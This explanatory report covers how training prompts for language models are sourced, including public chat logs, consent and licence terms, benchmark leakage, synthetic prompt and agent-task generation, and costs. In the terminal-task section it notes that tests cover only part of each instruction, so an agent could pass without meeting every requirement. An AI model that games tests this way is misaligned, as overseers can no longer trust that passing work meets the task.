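| Remove training prompts that contain personal information | Stop the model from learning customers' details |

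If a customer submitted the same page of instructions with 500 different product names, the first rule would remove most of the near-copies. The second rule limits any one customer to 0.6% of the 31,144 prompts in the reinforcement learning pool. Neither rule would detect two customers making the same request in different words.

Contractors also sorted a sample of the customers' prompts by use. Writing new text made up 46%, open questions 12%, brainstorming 11% and summarization only 4%. More than 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

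### Public collections of conversations

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, point out that companies have vast numbers of user prompts but often keep them private for competitive reasons. Other researchers therefore rely on public collections. Zheng and colleagues compare theirs with three earlier ones.

| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | Conversations | Writers | Languages | Average tokens per prompt |
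|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers | 338,704 | 143 | 1 | 19 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 66,497 | 13,500 | 35 | 37 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Visitors to a comparison site | 33,000 | 13,383 | 96 | 52 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to the same site | 1,000,000 | 210,479 | 154 | 70 |

The conversation count for HH-RLHF includes two conversations for each preference pair. Even when each pair is counted once, paid workers contributed more than 1,000 pairs each on average, compared with about five conversations per visitor in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The prompts for the last stage of Rufus-Air came from HH-RLHF, so at most 143 people wrote them.

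Zheng and colleagues collected LMSYS-Chat-1M between April and August 2023 on a free website that offered 25 models. Visitors did not need to register but had to accept terms that let the researchers release their conversations. The researchers tried to remove personal information and kept unsafe conversations for safety research. About half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, which is weak by present standards. Zheng and colleagues argue that the prompts are valuable on their own because another model can write new answers.

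The opening message of a conversation is the easiest to use. A later message such as "make it shorter" makes sense only after the earlier response, so a developer who uses it must either keep the old model's response in the prompt or generate a new one.

WildChat is larger. Ai2, the research institute that maintains it, offered free access to OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. Users did not need an account but had to consent twice. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), the second notice was clearer and said that their data could be published or shared. The first release contained about a million conversations. The latest, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, and its public version has 3.2 million conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that it excludes 1.54 million toxic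 ones.

Zheng and colleagues grouped 100,000 English conversations by topic and found that coding and software were the most common subjects. Creative writing is more prominent in WildChat.

### Who and what these collections overrepresent

Ai2 acknowledges that its chatbot mainly attracted developers and others connected with IT. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) measured how unusual these users were by comparing WildChat with private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, an assistant for the general public. The table covers people who used either service on ten days or fewer.

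| Subject | Share of Copilot conversations | Share of WildChat conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

WildChat's mix of subjects and tasks most resembled that of Copilot's most active users. A limit on prompts per user, like OpenAI's, would not correct this skew, because WildChat's light users also ask mostly about the same things as heavy users of other services. A developer would have to add prompts on the missing subjects or sample the common ones less often.

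The mix of requests also changes over time. Between April and September 2024, simple factual queries fell from 62% to 49% of Copilot conversations, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual users barely changed their habits, and that most of the shift came from new users with different habits. A pool of prompts from early users can therefore become unrepresentative even if those users keep asking for the same things.

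Free, anonymous access probably affects what people ask as well. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of personal disclosures in WildChat, warns that people may have used the service for sensitive or forbidden tasks. Toxic conversations make up about a third of the full WildChat-4.8M collection. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M but missed some harmful ones. Harmful prompts are useful for teaching a model when to refuse, so a developer who discards them all will need another source of prompts for safety training.

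Repetition is a larger problem than the datasets' reported sizes suggest. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* prepared WildChat-4.8M for its experiments in several steps.

| Step | Conversations left |
|---|---|
| Public version | 3,199,860 |
| Remove exact duplicates | 2,869,082 |
| Remove conversations already in the first release | 2,110,103 |
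| Keep only English | 1,016,665 |
| Remove conversations with frequently repeated 7-grams | 247,830 |

The last step removed 76% of the English conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson trace much of the repetition to programs that submitted the same template many times for tasks such as translation, especially after August 2024. Two of the 20 topic groups in LMSYS-Chat-1M also contain many copies of a template, probably from scripts. A filter for repeated phrases removes these copies, but it may also remove different requests that begin with the same popular instructions.

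Many user prompts also ask for things that models can already do. Hicke and Tomlinson had GPT-4o-mini judge whether WildChat users completed their tasks. Even among light users, the completion rate was at least 70% for every type of task except finding websites, and 94% for writing text. These judgements are rough. Two people who checked a sample agreed with each other only 62% of the time, and many conversations judged incomplete had no real task, such as those where the user only said hello.

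A task the original model completed can still be useful for training, since a reward model can distinguish a good story from an adequate one. Developers therefore need to measure difficulty with their own policy and reward, not by the original model's performance. Logs may also lack harder requests because users have learned not to make them, much as OpenAI's customers rarely gave GPT-3 instructions.

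### Questions from forums, textbooks and competitions

Many questions on the web come with a published answer, which user prompts usually lack. To turn these questions into training prompts, a developer downloads the pages and removes menus and advertising. The developer then uses rules or a language model to find the questions, separate them from their solutions, and extract the final answers for a checker. A language model can also write new questions from web text, but those are synthetic prompts.

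Extracting questions and answers takes more than copying text. A textbook exercise may depend on a diagram or the result of an earlier exercise, and the book may give answers to only some exercises. A forum thread may contain several conflicting replies, and the most popular one is not always right. Competition sites often publish short official answers that are easy to check against, but proof problems have no such answers.

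Developers can rewrite some questions to make their answers easier to check. If the answer is 7/12, the new version can ask for the sum of the numerator and denominator when the fraction is in lowest terms. The checker then only has to look for 19 rather than recognize every way of writing the fraction.

When an answer is missing, the developer can drop the question, use a judge instead of a checker, or have a stronger model answer it several times and store the most common result. The last option turns any mistake the stronger model makes consistently into a reference answer.

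Wrong answers are harder to notice than missing ones. Developers can check whether a stronger model ever reaches the stored answer, as Chang and colleagues did. If several strong models give answers that differ from the stored one, that is a good reason for a person to look at the question, though the cause may be an ambiguous question or a faulty checker.

### Benchmark questions in training data

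Competition problems have well-checked answers, but they appear in popular benchmarks and many public datasets. A policy trained on a test problem and its correct answer may score well on the test without improving at other problems. User logs carry the same risk because people type benchmark questions into chatbots. Zheng and colleagues warn that LMSYS-Chat-1M may contain questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chat.

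Chang and colleagues searched the public datasets behind Rufus-Air for leaked benchmark questions. For ten benchmarks, they took about 20 eight-word phrases from each test item and flagged any training sample that contained at least half of them. They removed 3,529 of the nine million fine-tuning samples, and 3,321 of those removed matched a single benchmark of terminal tasks. The search also flagged 11,874 samples for a software engineering benchmark, but they kept these because the matches came from standard testing code.

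They searched more thoroughly for test problems from mathematics and science benchmarks. First they checked every eight-word phrase and found 26 cases in which a training sample contained a test problem. They then used embeddings to find similar texts, read the closest matches, and confirmed another 42 cases, 62% of the total, that the phrase search had missed. To be safe, they removed 658 samples, including borderline ones. They ran the same checks on their reinforcement learning prompts, but say that such filters can't rule out all leakage.

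Most of the confirmed cases were problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), copied word for word or lightly reformatted. The phrase search found 25 matches from the 2024 exam and only one from 2026, so testing on problems newer than the training data is a useful addition to filtering.

Leakage can also occur when researchers make benchmarks from user prompts. Zheng and colleagues built Arena-Hard-200 from 200 difficult prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A developer who trains on the full collection and then uses that benchmark will test the model on prompts from its training data.

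### Consent and licences

The main AI companies have separate rules for consumer and business accounts. The table summarizes their terms as of late 2026, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* with its questions and answers.

| Company | Training on consumer chats | Possible uses after opting out | Business accounts |
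|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed unless the user opts out | Training on whole conversations in which the user gives feedback | No training by default; organizations can opt in |
| Anthropic | Allowed while the training setting is on | Safety models and safety research, if a safety filter flags the chat | Separate terms |
| Google | Allowed while the Keep Activity setting is on | Improving its services with the user's feedback and up to 24 hours of chats | Terms may differ for work and school accounts |

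OpenAI's consumer rule covers ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Its business rule also covers the API, which lets other companies' software use its models. API customers can choose to share their inputs and outputs for a whole organization or a single project. InstructGPT's prompts came from API customers who had only received a notice, so OpenAI would now need those customers to opt in before it could train on their prompts.

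According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company's approach since October 2025 has been to train on chats if users choose to allow this. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls it a change from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now use chats unless the user turns the setting off. Anthropic keeps users' data for five years if they allow training and for 30 days if they do not. Turning the setting off keeps stored chats out of future training runs, but not out of models that Anthropic has already trained or begun to train.

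Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Reviewers rate responses and suggest better ones, so the logs can provide both prompts and written answers. Google says the settings do not control its use of chats to create anonymized data for improving its services. Neither OpenAI nor Google trains on temporary chats, except for any feedback that users submit to Google.

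These privacy rules also affect what a pool covers. Consumer chats probably contain too little of the work that companies do through business accounts. People with sensitive questions may also opt out more often, which would make their needs harder to learn from the logs.

Public collections have their own licences. Hicke and Tomlinson report that WildChat-4.8M has an Open Data Commons Attribution licence, which allows reuse with credit. According to *Value Portrait* (2025), the licence for LMSYS-Chat-1M permits research and commercial use but forbids users to pass the data on or try to identify people in it.

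Stored answers can bring further restrictions. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), for example, prohibited customers from using the service to develop competing models. Using prompts without their stored answers avoids questions about the rights to those answers, but the prompts can raise rights questions too. A publisher may own the copyright in a textbook exercise, and a forum may set conditions for reusing its posts.

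### Do user prompts train better models than other prompts?

The closest thing to a controlled test comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) took the opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Filtering out toxic conversations left 732,392 messages, and removing duplicates left 453,889. They had newer models write the answers and compared the results with Magpie, a family of datasets in which language models wrote both the prompts and the answers.

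Two comparisons used the same model to write the answers and the same number of examples. Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on each dataset and then tested on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores responses from 1 to 10.

| Model that wrote the answers | Examples | Score with model-written prompts | Score with user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

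Ma and colleagues attribute the difference entirely to the prompts, but other explanations are possible. To match the size of the Magpie datasets, they kept the examples whose answers a language model had scored highest. In the first comparison, that was only the top 11% of their examples, so stricter selection may have contributed. MT-Bench has just 80 test items, and Zheng and colleagues had warned that some of them might be in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

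The advantage did not extend to OLMo-2, a model from another family, which scored 6.49 after training on user prompts and 6.85 after training on a Magpie dataset. User prompts gave a better score on the first turn of each conversation but a much worse one on the second, probably because the Magpie dataset contained conversations with several turns and the user dataset did not. Different models had also written the answers in the two datasets.

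Answer quality also had a large effect in the same study. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 4.15 when it trained on user prompts with the best of their original answers from 2023, compared with 6.82 when Llama-3.1-405B had rewritten the answers. Replacing the answers added 2.7 points, while replacing model-written prompts with user prompts added 0.6 to 0.7. The old answers were far worse than the new ones, so the ratio between these gains may not hold generally, but the result counts against the claim that prompts matter more than answers in fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the policy would write its own answers, so the advantage of user prompts could be larger or smaller.

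An older comparison suggests that prompts should at least resemble real use. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned separate GPT-3 models on about a million examples each from two academic collections, FLAN and T0, which turn standard language tests into instructions. Contractors preferred the FLAN model's responses to those of OpenAI's own fine-tuned model only 30% of the time, and the T0 model's only 27%, even though OpenAI's model had trained on only about 13,000 prompts. The researchers note that classification and question answering, common in academic datasets, made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

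That result is not evidence for user logs in particular, because contractors wrote 89% of the prompts used to train OpenAI's fine-tuned model. They also wrote the answers it was trained on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. The result does suggest that paid writers can produce useful prompts if they know what customers want.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal budgets. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. For helpfulness, synthetic data did at least as well as every human dataset at every budget they tried with both. 10,000 human examples from HelpSteer3, which cost more than ten times as much as the largest synthetic dataset, gave better results than the best synthetic data for two of the three models. For summarization,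 human data never matched synthetic data.

The prompts, responses and labels all differed between these datasets, so the results can't show which source has better prompts. The helpfulness test may also have favoured the synthetic data, because Banerjee and colleagues took the test prompts from HH-RLHF and had modelled the structure of the synthetic conversations on the same dataset. HelpSteer3 came from a separate project. They also mixed human and synthetic data, but on average no mixture beat the best single-source result.

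## How are prompts generated synthetically, and how well do they work?

A synthetic prompt is one that a language model writes. Anthropic used such prompts for an early assistant, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The researchers had 137,000 prompts from paid workers. To get more, they showed a large language model about ten good queries from people and had it write similar ones. This added 369,000 prompts, which made up 73% of the combined pool.

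Reinforcement learning was about equally efficient with either set, though the researchers give no figures, and they used both for greater variety. The new prompts needed no written answers. The reward model was probably about as accurate on both sets, because it had learned from the workers' conversations and the new prompts imitated the workers' queries. Synthetic prompts on unfamiliar subjects might not work as well.

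### Six ways to generate a prompt

The simplest way to generate more prompts like the ones a developer already has, used by Anthropic, is to give a model a list of ten and have it continue the list. If the list includes the request for a story about a bear and a seal, the model might add a request for a poem about a lost umbrella.

A model can also rewrite the bear request to make it harder, for example by requiring the seal to tell the story without mentioning water. But extra conditions don't always make a request harder. *AutoGym* (2026) reports that when a model generates tasks in a single pass, models of similar ability can often solve them despite their convoluted wording.

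A safer approach is to measure the difficulty after each rewrite, as Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*. A teacher model wrote a programming problem, and a student model attempted it, usually 32 times. The teacher then received the pass rate and some of the solutions, and wrote a harder version if the pass rate was above 65% or an easier one if it was zero. One problem was to count the combinations of dice that add up to a given total, and the student solved it in seven of eight attempts. After the teacher added a limit on the number of dice, the student solved it in only two of eight. Six rounds of revision gave about four times as many usable problems as the same number of separate attempts.

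Another method gives the model a persona or a topic. A model told to write as a nursery teacher might ask for a two-minute bear story with a line for the children to shout. Personas can change a prompt's setting without changing the skills it requires, as in the mathematics problems that Jung and colleagues compared. They may be more useful where wording matters. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) had six models write car-search queries, then trained smaller models to turn queries into search settings. Adding personality traits to the generators' instructions raised the smaller models' scores on queries written by people by 1.1 to 2.1 points.

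A chat model can also write a user's message without being given an example or topic. Such models train on conversations in which special markers show whose turn it is. If the developer supplies only the marker that opens the user's turn, the model continues with a plausible request, though any particular topic comes up only by chance. This method produced the Magpie datasets, which gave lower scores than user prompts in two comparisons by Ma and colleagues. Chat training may make a model worse at imitating users. In a small test in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), a pretrained model imitated users' behaviour on a writing task better than its chat-trained version did.

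Documents can supply both a question and its answer. A model given an article on hibernation might write a question about why bears lose so little muscle over the winter and copy the answer from it. The policy would receive only the question.

Finally, a model can write its own training problems. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a loop in which a challenger learns to write problems that extend a solver's abilities, and the solver trains on them. The challenger might write a problem about how long a bear takes to walk 12 km to the beach at 4 km/h and back at 3 km/h. R-Zero, a 2025 system of this kind, uses the most common answer as the reference and keeps a problem if 30% to 80% of the solver's attempts give that answer. If six of ten attempts gave seven hours, it would keep this problem. This method would not work for the request for a bear story, because no two stories would match.

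### When the answer is the hard part

A synthetic request for a story about a bear can be used for training as soon as the model has written it, because a reward model can score the responses. A mathematics problem also needs a correct answer, and a programming problem needs tests. The answer or tests can be harder to produce than the problem. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna et al., 2026) notes that an earlier project, rStar-Coder, generated 1.66 million programming problems but obtained tests for only 380,000 (23%).

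One solution is to start from the answer. In a study by Sancaktar and colleagues, a teacher model wrote a function and several inputs, and running the function gave the correct outputs. The policy had to reconstruct the function from a description and some of the input–output pairs. The remaining pairs served as a hidden test.

This makes the outputs correct but doesn't guarantee a good test. In one example, the teacher wrote a function that decides whether a set of jobs with dependencies and deadlines can finish in time. The description was missing, and the correct output for all five inputs was "True". The student passed in all eight attempts, once by just adding up the lengths of the jobs. A program that always returned "True" would have passed too. The teacher revised the problem because of the perfect pass rate, and the student solved the next version in five of eight attempts.

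### Synthetic and real programming problems

Sancaktar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on several pools of problems, using the same compute for each. Increasing the number of real competition problems from 25,000 to 81,000 brought little improvement. A model trained on the original 25,000 plus 20,000 synthetic problems outperformed the one trained on 81,000 real problems on every part of LiveCodeBench except the medium-difficulty problems.

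Synthetic problems also improved the coding scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-32B. Their mathematics scores rose too, but those of Qwen3-8B stayed about the same or fell slightly.

The synthetic problems also had a different format from the real ones, and the researchers had removed synthetic problems with a pass rate below 1% or above 97%. Either difference could explain part of the gain. The filter still left many easy problems. When Qwen3-8B trained on synthetic problems alone, it matched the overall coding score it reached with real ones, but it improved mainly on easy test problems and got worse on medium ones.

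The teacher based each problem on either a solution to a real problem in the pool or a random excerpt of 25 to 50 lines from public code. The researchers matched the two sets for difficulty. The problems based on random code gave somewhat higher coding scores when added to the real problems, which the researchers attribute to greater diversity. When the policy trained only on synthetic problems, the two sets gave similar results, and the policy learned slightly faster from the problems based on real solutions. Random code therefore seems to help mainly by adding material that the rest of the pool lacks.

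Variety in the type of task had a clearer effect. The researchers divided 20,000 synthetic problems among four tasks: writing a function, predicting its output, finding an input that gives a certain output, and finding an input that makes a test fail. This mixture gave better mathematics scores than 20,000 function-writing problems did. It also made the policy slightly less likely to solve a coding problem on a single attempt, but more likely to solve it at least once in ten attempts.

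### Checkable tasks from ordinary text

Golden Goose, a method from Lu and colleagues at NVIDIA, also starts from the answer. It uses text that a program can't normally check, such as proofs from a mathematics forum, textbook explanations and programming problems without tests. GPT-5 removes a passage with important reasoning steps and writes wrong alternatives in a similar style. The policy reads the remaining text and chooses the missing passage from nine options, so the checker only compares one letter.

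One textbook passage explains why copper sulfate solution turns dark blue when someone adds ammonia. GPT-5 removed the equation in which ammonia reacts with water to form ammonium and hydroxide ions. The wrong options include similar equations with other products.

The researchers also considered having the policy write the missing passage, with a language model as the judge. But the policy they tested failed every attempt on 83% of the mathematics tasks, largely because it ignored the gap and solved the whole problem from the beginning. When the policy instead chose from three options, most tasks were too easy because it could eliminate the wrong ones. With nine options, more than 70% of the tasks produced both right and wrong choices in 16 attempts, as GRPO requires. This figure probably overstates how useful the tasks are, since random guessing would also produce both right and wrong choices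 85% of the time.

The training results are better evidence. The researchers generated about 700,000 tasks and added them to a pool of 136,000 prompts on which a 1.5-billion-parameter model had stopped improving. They then trained the model for another 1,100 GPU hours on either the original pool or the enlarged one.

| Pool for the additional training | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
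| Original | +0.63 | +0.95 | +0.13 |
| Original and new tasks | +2.71 | +2.12 | +3.48 |

Most of the benchmarks were not multiple choice, so the model had learned more than how to eliminate options. The larger Qwen3-4B-Instruct stopped improving on the original pool after about 300 steps. Further training on that pool lowered its average over 15 benchmarks by 0.79 points, while training on the enlarged pool raised it by 2.27. The run on the enlarged pool was also longer, at 270 steps compared with 156. Neither experiment included an equally large set of new human-written problems, so part of the benefit may come from new tasks of any kind.

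Lu and colleagues also created 180,000 cybersecurity tasks from web pages. GPT-5 first extracted a useful passage from each page, and the researchers removed tasks that the policy solved in all 16 attempts. After 100 training steps, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three cybersecurity tests rose from 74.6 to 79.0. Most of the gain came from a multiple-choice test, on which the score rose by 10.4 points, compared with 2.3 and 0.7 points on the other two.

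### Generating tasks for agents

A task for an agent includes an instruction, a software environment and tests, all of which must agree. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, generated tasks for agents that work in a command-line terminal. They started with 639 tasks from a dataset based on records of real terminal use. In each round, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made existing tasks harder in the following order:

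1. Choose one of 40 types of change and plan what the new task will require.
2. Add steps to the reference solution.
3. Add any files, software or settings that the new steps need.
4. Update the tests to check the new results.
5. Rewrite the instruction to match.

The researchers then ran the reference solution in a fresh copy of the environment and kept the task only if the solution passed the tests. They also checked that the agent could find every tested requirement in the instruction or the files. Accepted tasks became starting points for the next round.

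Fifteen rounds produced 37,484 tasks. From the first round to the last, the median solution grew from 67 to 374 lines, while the median instruction grew only from 85 to 122 words. The share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could solve within four attempts fell from 90% to 2.5%.

In a smaller test, 66% of tasks passed validation when the model wrote the solution first, compared with 42% when it wrote the instruction first. Building on tasks that had already passed raised the success rate to 74%.

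PPO training on the tasks raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 41.2% to 49.4%. Supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by Qwen3.5 models reached 47.9%, so the tasks were useful even without reinforcement learning. Even in the last round, however, the tests covered a median of only 57% of the requirements in a task's instruction, up from 42% in the first. An agent could therefore pass the tests for some tasks without meeting every requirement.

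### Repeated ideas

A model that writes prompts without seeing its earlier ones keeps returning to the same ideas. The same happens with stories. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports an experiment in which half of 20,000 generated stories contained a lighthouse.

In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) had GPT-5-mini write 1,000 items of each of three kinds in batches of five, with no memory of earlier batches. They counted how many of the last 250 were near-duplicates of the first 250. They then added a filter that rejected any item whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.85 to that of an earlier item. In a third version, the instructions also listed recent and overused ideas and directed the model towards neglected categories.

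| Model and type of item | Near-duplicates without a filter | Rejected by the filter | Rejected with better instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, packaging ideas | 4.0% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, creative-writing prompts | 8.4% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, exam questions | 34.0% | 15.5% | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, packaging ideas | – | 30.1% | 11.0% |

No near-duplicates remained after filtering, which is unsurprising because the filter and the measure used the same threshold. The share of ideas counted as near-duplicates also depends on the embedding model. With a different model, it was only 0.8% for the unfiltered packaging ideas.

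A filter that compares problems by wording or topic can miss that they require the same reasoning. According to *R-Diverse*, this happens in R-Zero, which usually stops improving or gets worse after three rounds. The paper's method compares problems by the skills they require, and its solver improved over all five rounds.

### Unrealistic and impossible requests

Language models tend to write longer and more polished requests than people do. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing a search user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Changing the model's instructions, even to include real messages as examples, made it only slightly more realistic. A classifier could still distinguish real from simulated sessions with a score of at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

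The gap was even larger for the car searches, where Ventirozos and colleagues found that synthetic queries averaged 17.6 words and customers' queries 4.8. Nearly half of the customers' queries had at most two words. Instructions to use sentence fragments and other common search forms brought the synthetic queries closer to real ones.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reports that assistants trained with more realistic simulated users did better on held-out real conversations. The training seemed to improve how an assistant engaged with the user but had little effect on its ability to solve problems.

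Agent tasks can be impossible as well as unrealistic. A model that knows a calendar app only from a description may ask the agent to delete a meeting that doesn't exist. Ramrakhya, Szot and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration*, therefore had a model explore each app before writing tasks. They compared this method with two alternatives, using 5,000 Android tasks from each. An existing agent attempted the tasks, and a smaller model learned from its successful attempts.

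| How the model generated tasks | Tasks the existing agent completed | Test score of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| From a description and a starting screenshot | 21.3% | 28.8% |
| By carrying out a series of small goals and summarizing them as one task | 56.4% | 21.6% |
| After exploring the app | 46.0% | 38.2% |

The second method produced the most achievable tasks but the worst agent, because the tasks were easier and less varied. A high completion rate alone therefore doesn't show that a set of tasks is useful.

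For reinforcement learning, the researchers started with about 20,000 Android tasks and kept the 8,000 that the existing agent had completed. Training on these raised a 3-billion-parameter model's test score from 34.2% to 39.9%. The filter probably removed some tasks that were possible but too hard for that agent.

Running a reference solution avoids this problem because it shows that a task is possible even if no agent has solved it. For the terminal tasks, this check rejected 18% to 26% of candidates in each round. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a further check, in which the test must fail in the starting state and pass in the finished one. This would catch a test that an agent could pass by doing nothing, but not one that checks for the wrong result.

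### Wrong answers

Answers are least reliable when the model that writes the problems also solves them. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to check 200 problems from each of five R-Zero rounds. The share of valid problems fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the last.

R-Zero's filter made this worse. Only 27.6% of the problems it kept in the fifth round were valid, probably because the solver's attempts at an ambiguous problem give different answers, so their agreement often falls in the range that R-Zero accepts. When the solver has mastered a clear problem, its answers nearly all agree, and the filter removes the problem. The researchers also trained a model on 1,273 of the problems, 766 of them valid, and on a version with the invalid ones repaired. They concluded that invalid problems contribute to the solver's decline.

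*RISE* (2026), which applies self-play to models that can process images, also uses a copy of the solver to check whether questions are valid. The result affects the challenger's reward, so the challenger gains less from questions that are hard only because they make no sense. But the copy may make the same mistakes as the solver.

Labels can also be wrong when a model writes a prompt to fit an existing answer. If a car search specifies a maximum price, for example, the generated query might leave out the word "under". Ventirozos and colleagues had three language models examine 927 synthetic queries that every trained model had misinterpreted. By majority vote, the three models attributed 37% of the errors to the generator, most often because it had dropped a condition. Since these were the hardest cases, the error rate across all the queries is probably lower.

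### Blind spots

Filtering can remove bad prompts but can't add kinds that the generator never writes. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that synthetic data is most useful for rare, difficult and safety-relevant situations, such as a user gradually revealing a crisis, but that ordinary sampling seldom produces them. A list of personas or scenarios helps only with situations its designer thought of. For example, Ramrakhya and colleagues' exploration method generated few desktop tasks involving web searches or several applications, which they attribute to a lack of variety in their written guidelines.

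Rare subjects can also disappear as a model builds new tasks from old ones. Li and colleagues found that the entropy of their subject categories barely changed, from 0.821 in the starting tasks to 0.817 in the fifteenth round, on a scale where 1 means the tasks are spread perfectly evenly across categories. Yet the last round had no tasks on machine learning or virtualization, which together made up about 0.5% of the starting tasks. They limited how many tasks could come from one source or category, but set no minimum for any category.

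Combining several generators may cover situations that one alone would miss. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), models fine-tuned on data from several generators predicted human-written text better than models fine-tuned on data from one. But generators with similar training may overlook the same situations, so a developer still needs real prompts to find what is missing.

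## What does a useful prompt cost from each source?

A prompt that fails a filter still costs money to obtain and check. The cost of a useful prompt is therefore

(cost of obtaining a candidate + cost of checking it) / share of candidates kept.

If a writer charges $4 per prompt, checking each one costs $1, and half of them pass, each useful prompt costs $10. Whatever the prompt's source, the developer also pays to sample and score responses each time training uses it.

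Prompts with a low price per item can still be expensive if few of them are useful. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated preference pairs to their initial set, their reward model barely improved.

### Prices for human work

The median advertised rate for AI training work was $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, based on 3,262 rates in AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026). The job board can earn referral commissions. The median for coding work was $60, according to its *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026). *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, gives $90 on 4 December for mathematics and science roles open to US residents. Within a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one. Lawyers could earn up to $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400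 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Developers probably pay more than these rates, since the platforms need a margin.

The cost of a prompt also depends on what comes with it. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a project in which hundreds of people wrote example questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Each task took several hours, while writing only the question might take minutes. At $45 an hour, the lowest rate in an advertisement one of the workers saw, a three-hour task would cost $135.

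Judging text costs less than writing it. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labelling a short TikTok comment cost $0.083 with human labellers and about $0.001 with GPT-5.2 (April 2026). Liu and colleagues estimated in July 2025 that each human-labelled preference pair cost them $0.10 to $0.70. Banerjee and colleagues use a figure of $1.30 for a conversation with a preference label, based on what an earlier project paid its workers in 2022.

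Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a small contract for preference data at about $500,000 in 2026, with delivery over six weeks. Buyers can expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones, so each useful item costs more than the price per delivered item.

### Prices for model work

Banerjee and colleagues calculated the cost of their synthetic data from the July 2026 prices of Groq, a company that runs open models for customers. Groq charged $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.08 per million output tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters, and $0.29 and $0.59 for one with 32 billion.

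At these prices, generating the conversations for their helpfulness dataset cost $15.56. After filtering, 105,882 conversations remained, each with two candidate responses, so each conversation cost about $0.00015. Having the larger model judge each pair of responses 32 times cost $1,052.67, or 99% of the total. A prompt pool doesn't need the responses or the labels, so a developer who only wants prompts can avoid nearly all of this cost.

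Reference responses can cost more than the prompts. *Writing-RL* (2025) spent $608.71 on reference responses, mostly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used 76 GPU hours for local sampling and scoring. Later training runs can reuse the dataset but must generate their own rollouts.

### The cost of 100,000 useful prompts

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 open-ended requests, like the one for a bear story, that a reward model can score without reference answers. A language model checks each candidate for $0.001, the April 2026 price of a GPT-5.2 label. The other assumptions are:

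- Paid writers spend five minutes on a prompt at $50 an hour, and the developer keeps 80% of their prompts.
- The developer already has user logs, so another candidate costs nothing. It keeps 7.7%, the share of the public WildChat-4.8M conversations that remained after the removal of duplicates, other languages and repeated templates.
- For web extraction, a 32-billion-parameter model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200, which costs $0.0007 at July 2026 prices. The developer keeps 10% of the questions.
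- A model writes prompts for $0.00015 each, and the developer keeps half of them.

The last column adds $0.083 for a person to read every candidate.

| Source | Cost per useful prompt | Cost of 100,000 | Cost of 100,000 if a person reads every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid writers | $5.21 | $521,000 | $531,000 |
| Web extraction | $0.017 | $1,700 | $85,000 |
| User logs | $0.013 | $1,300 | $108,000 |
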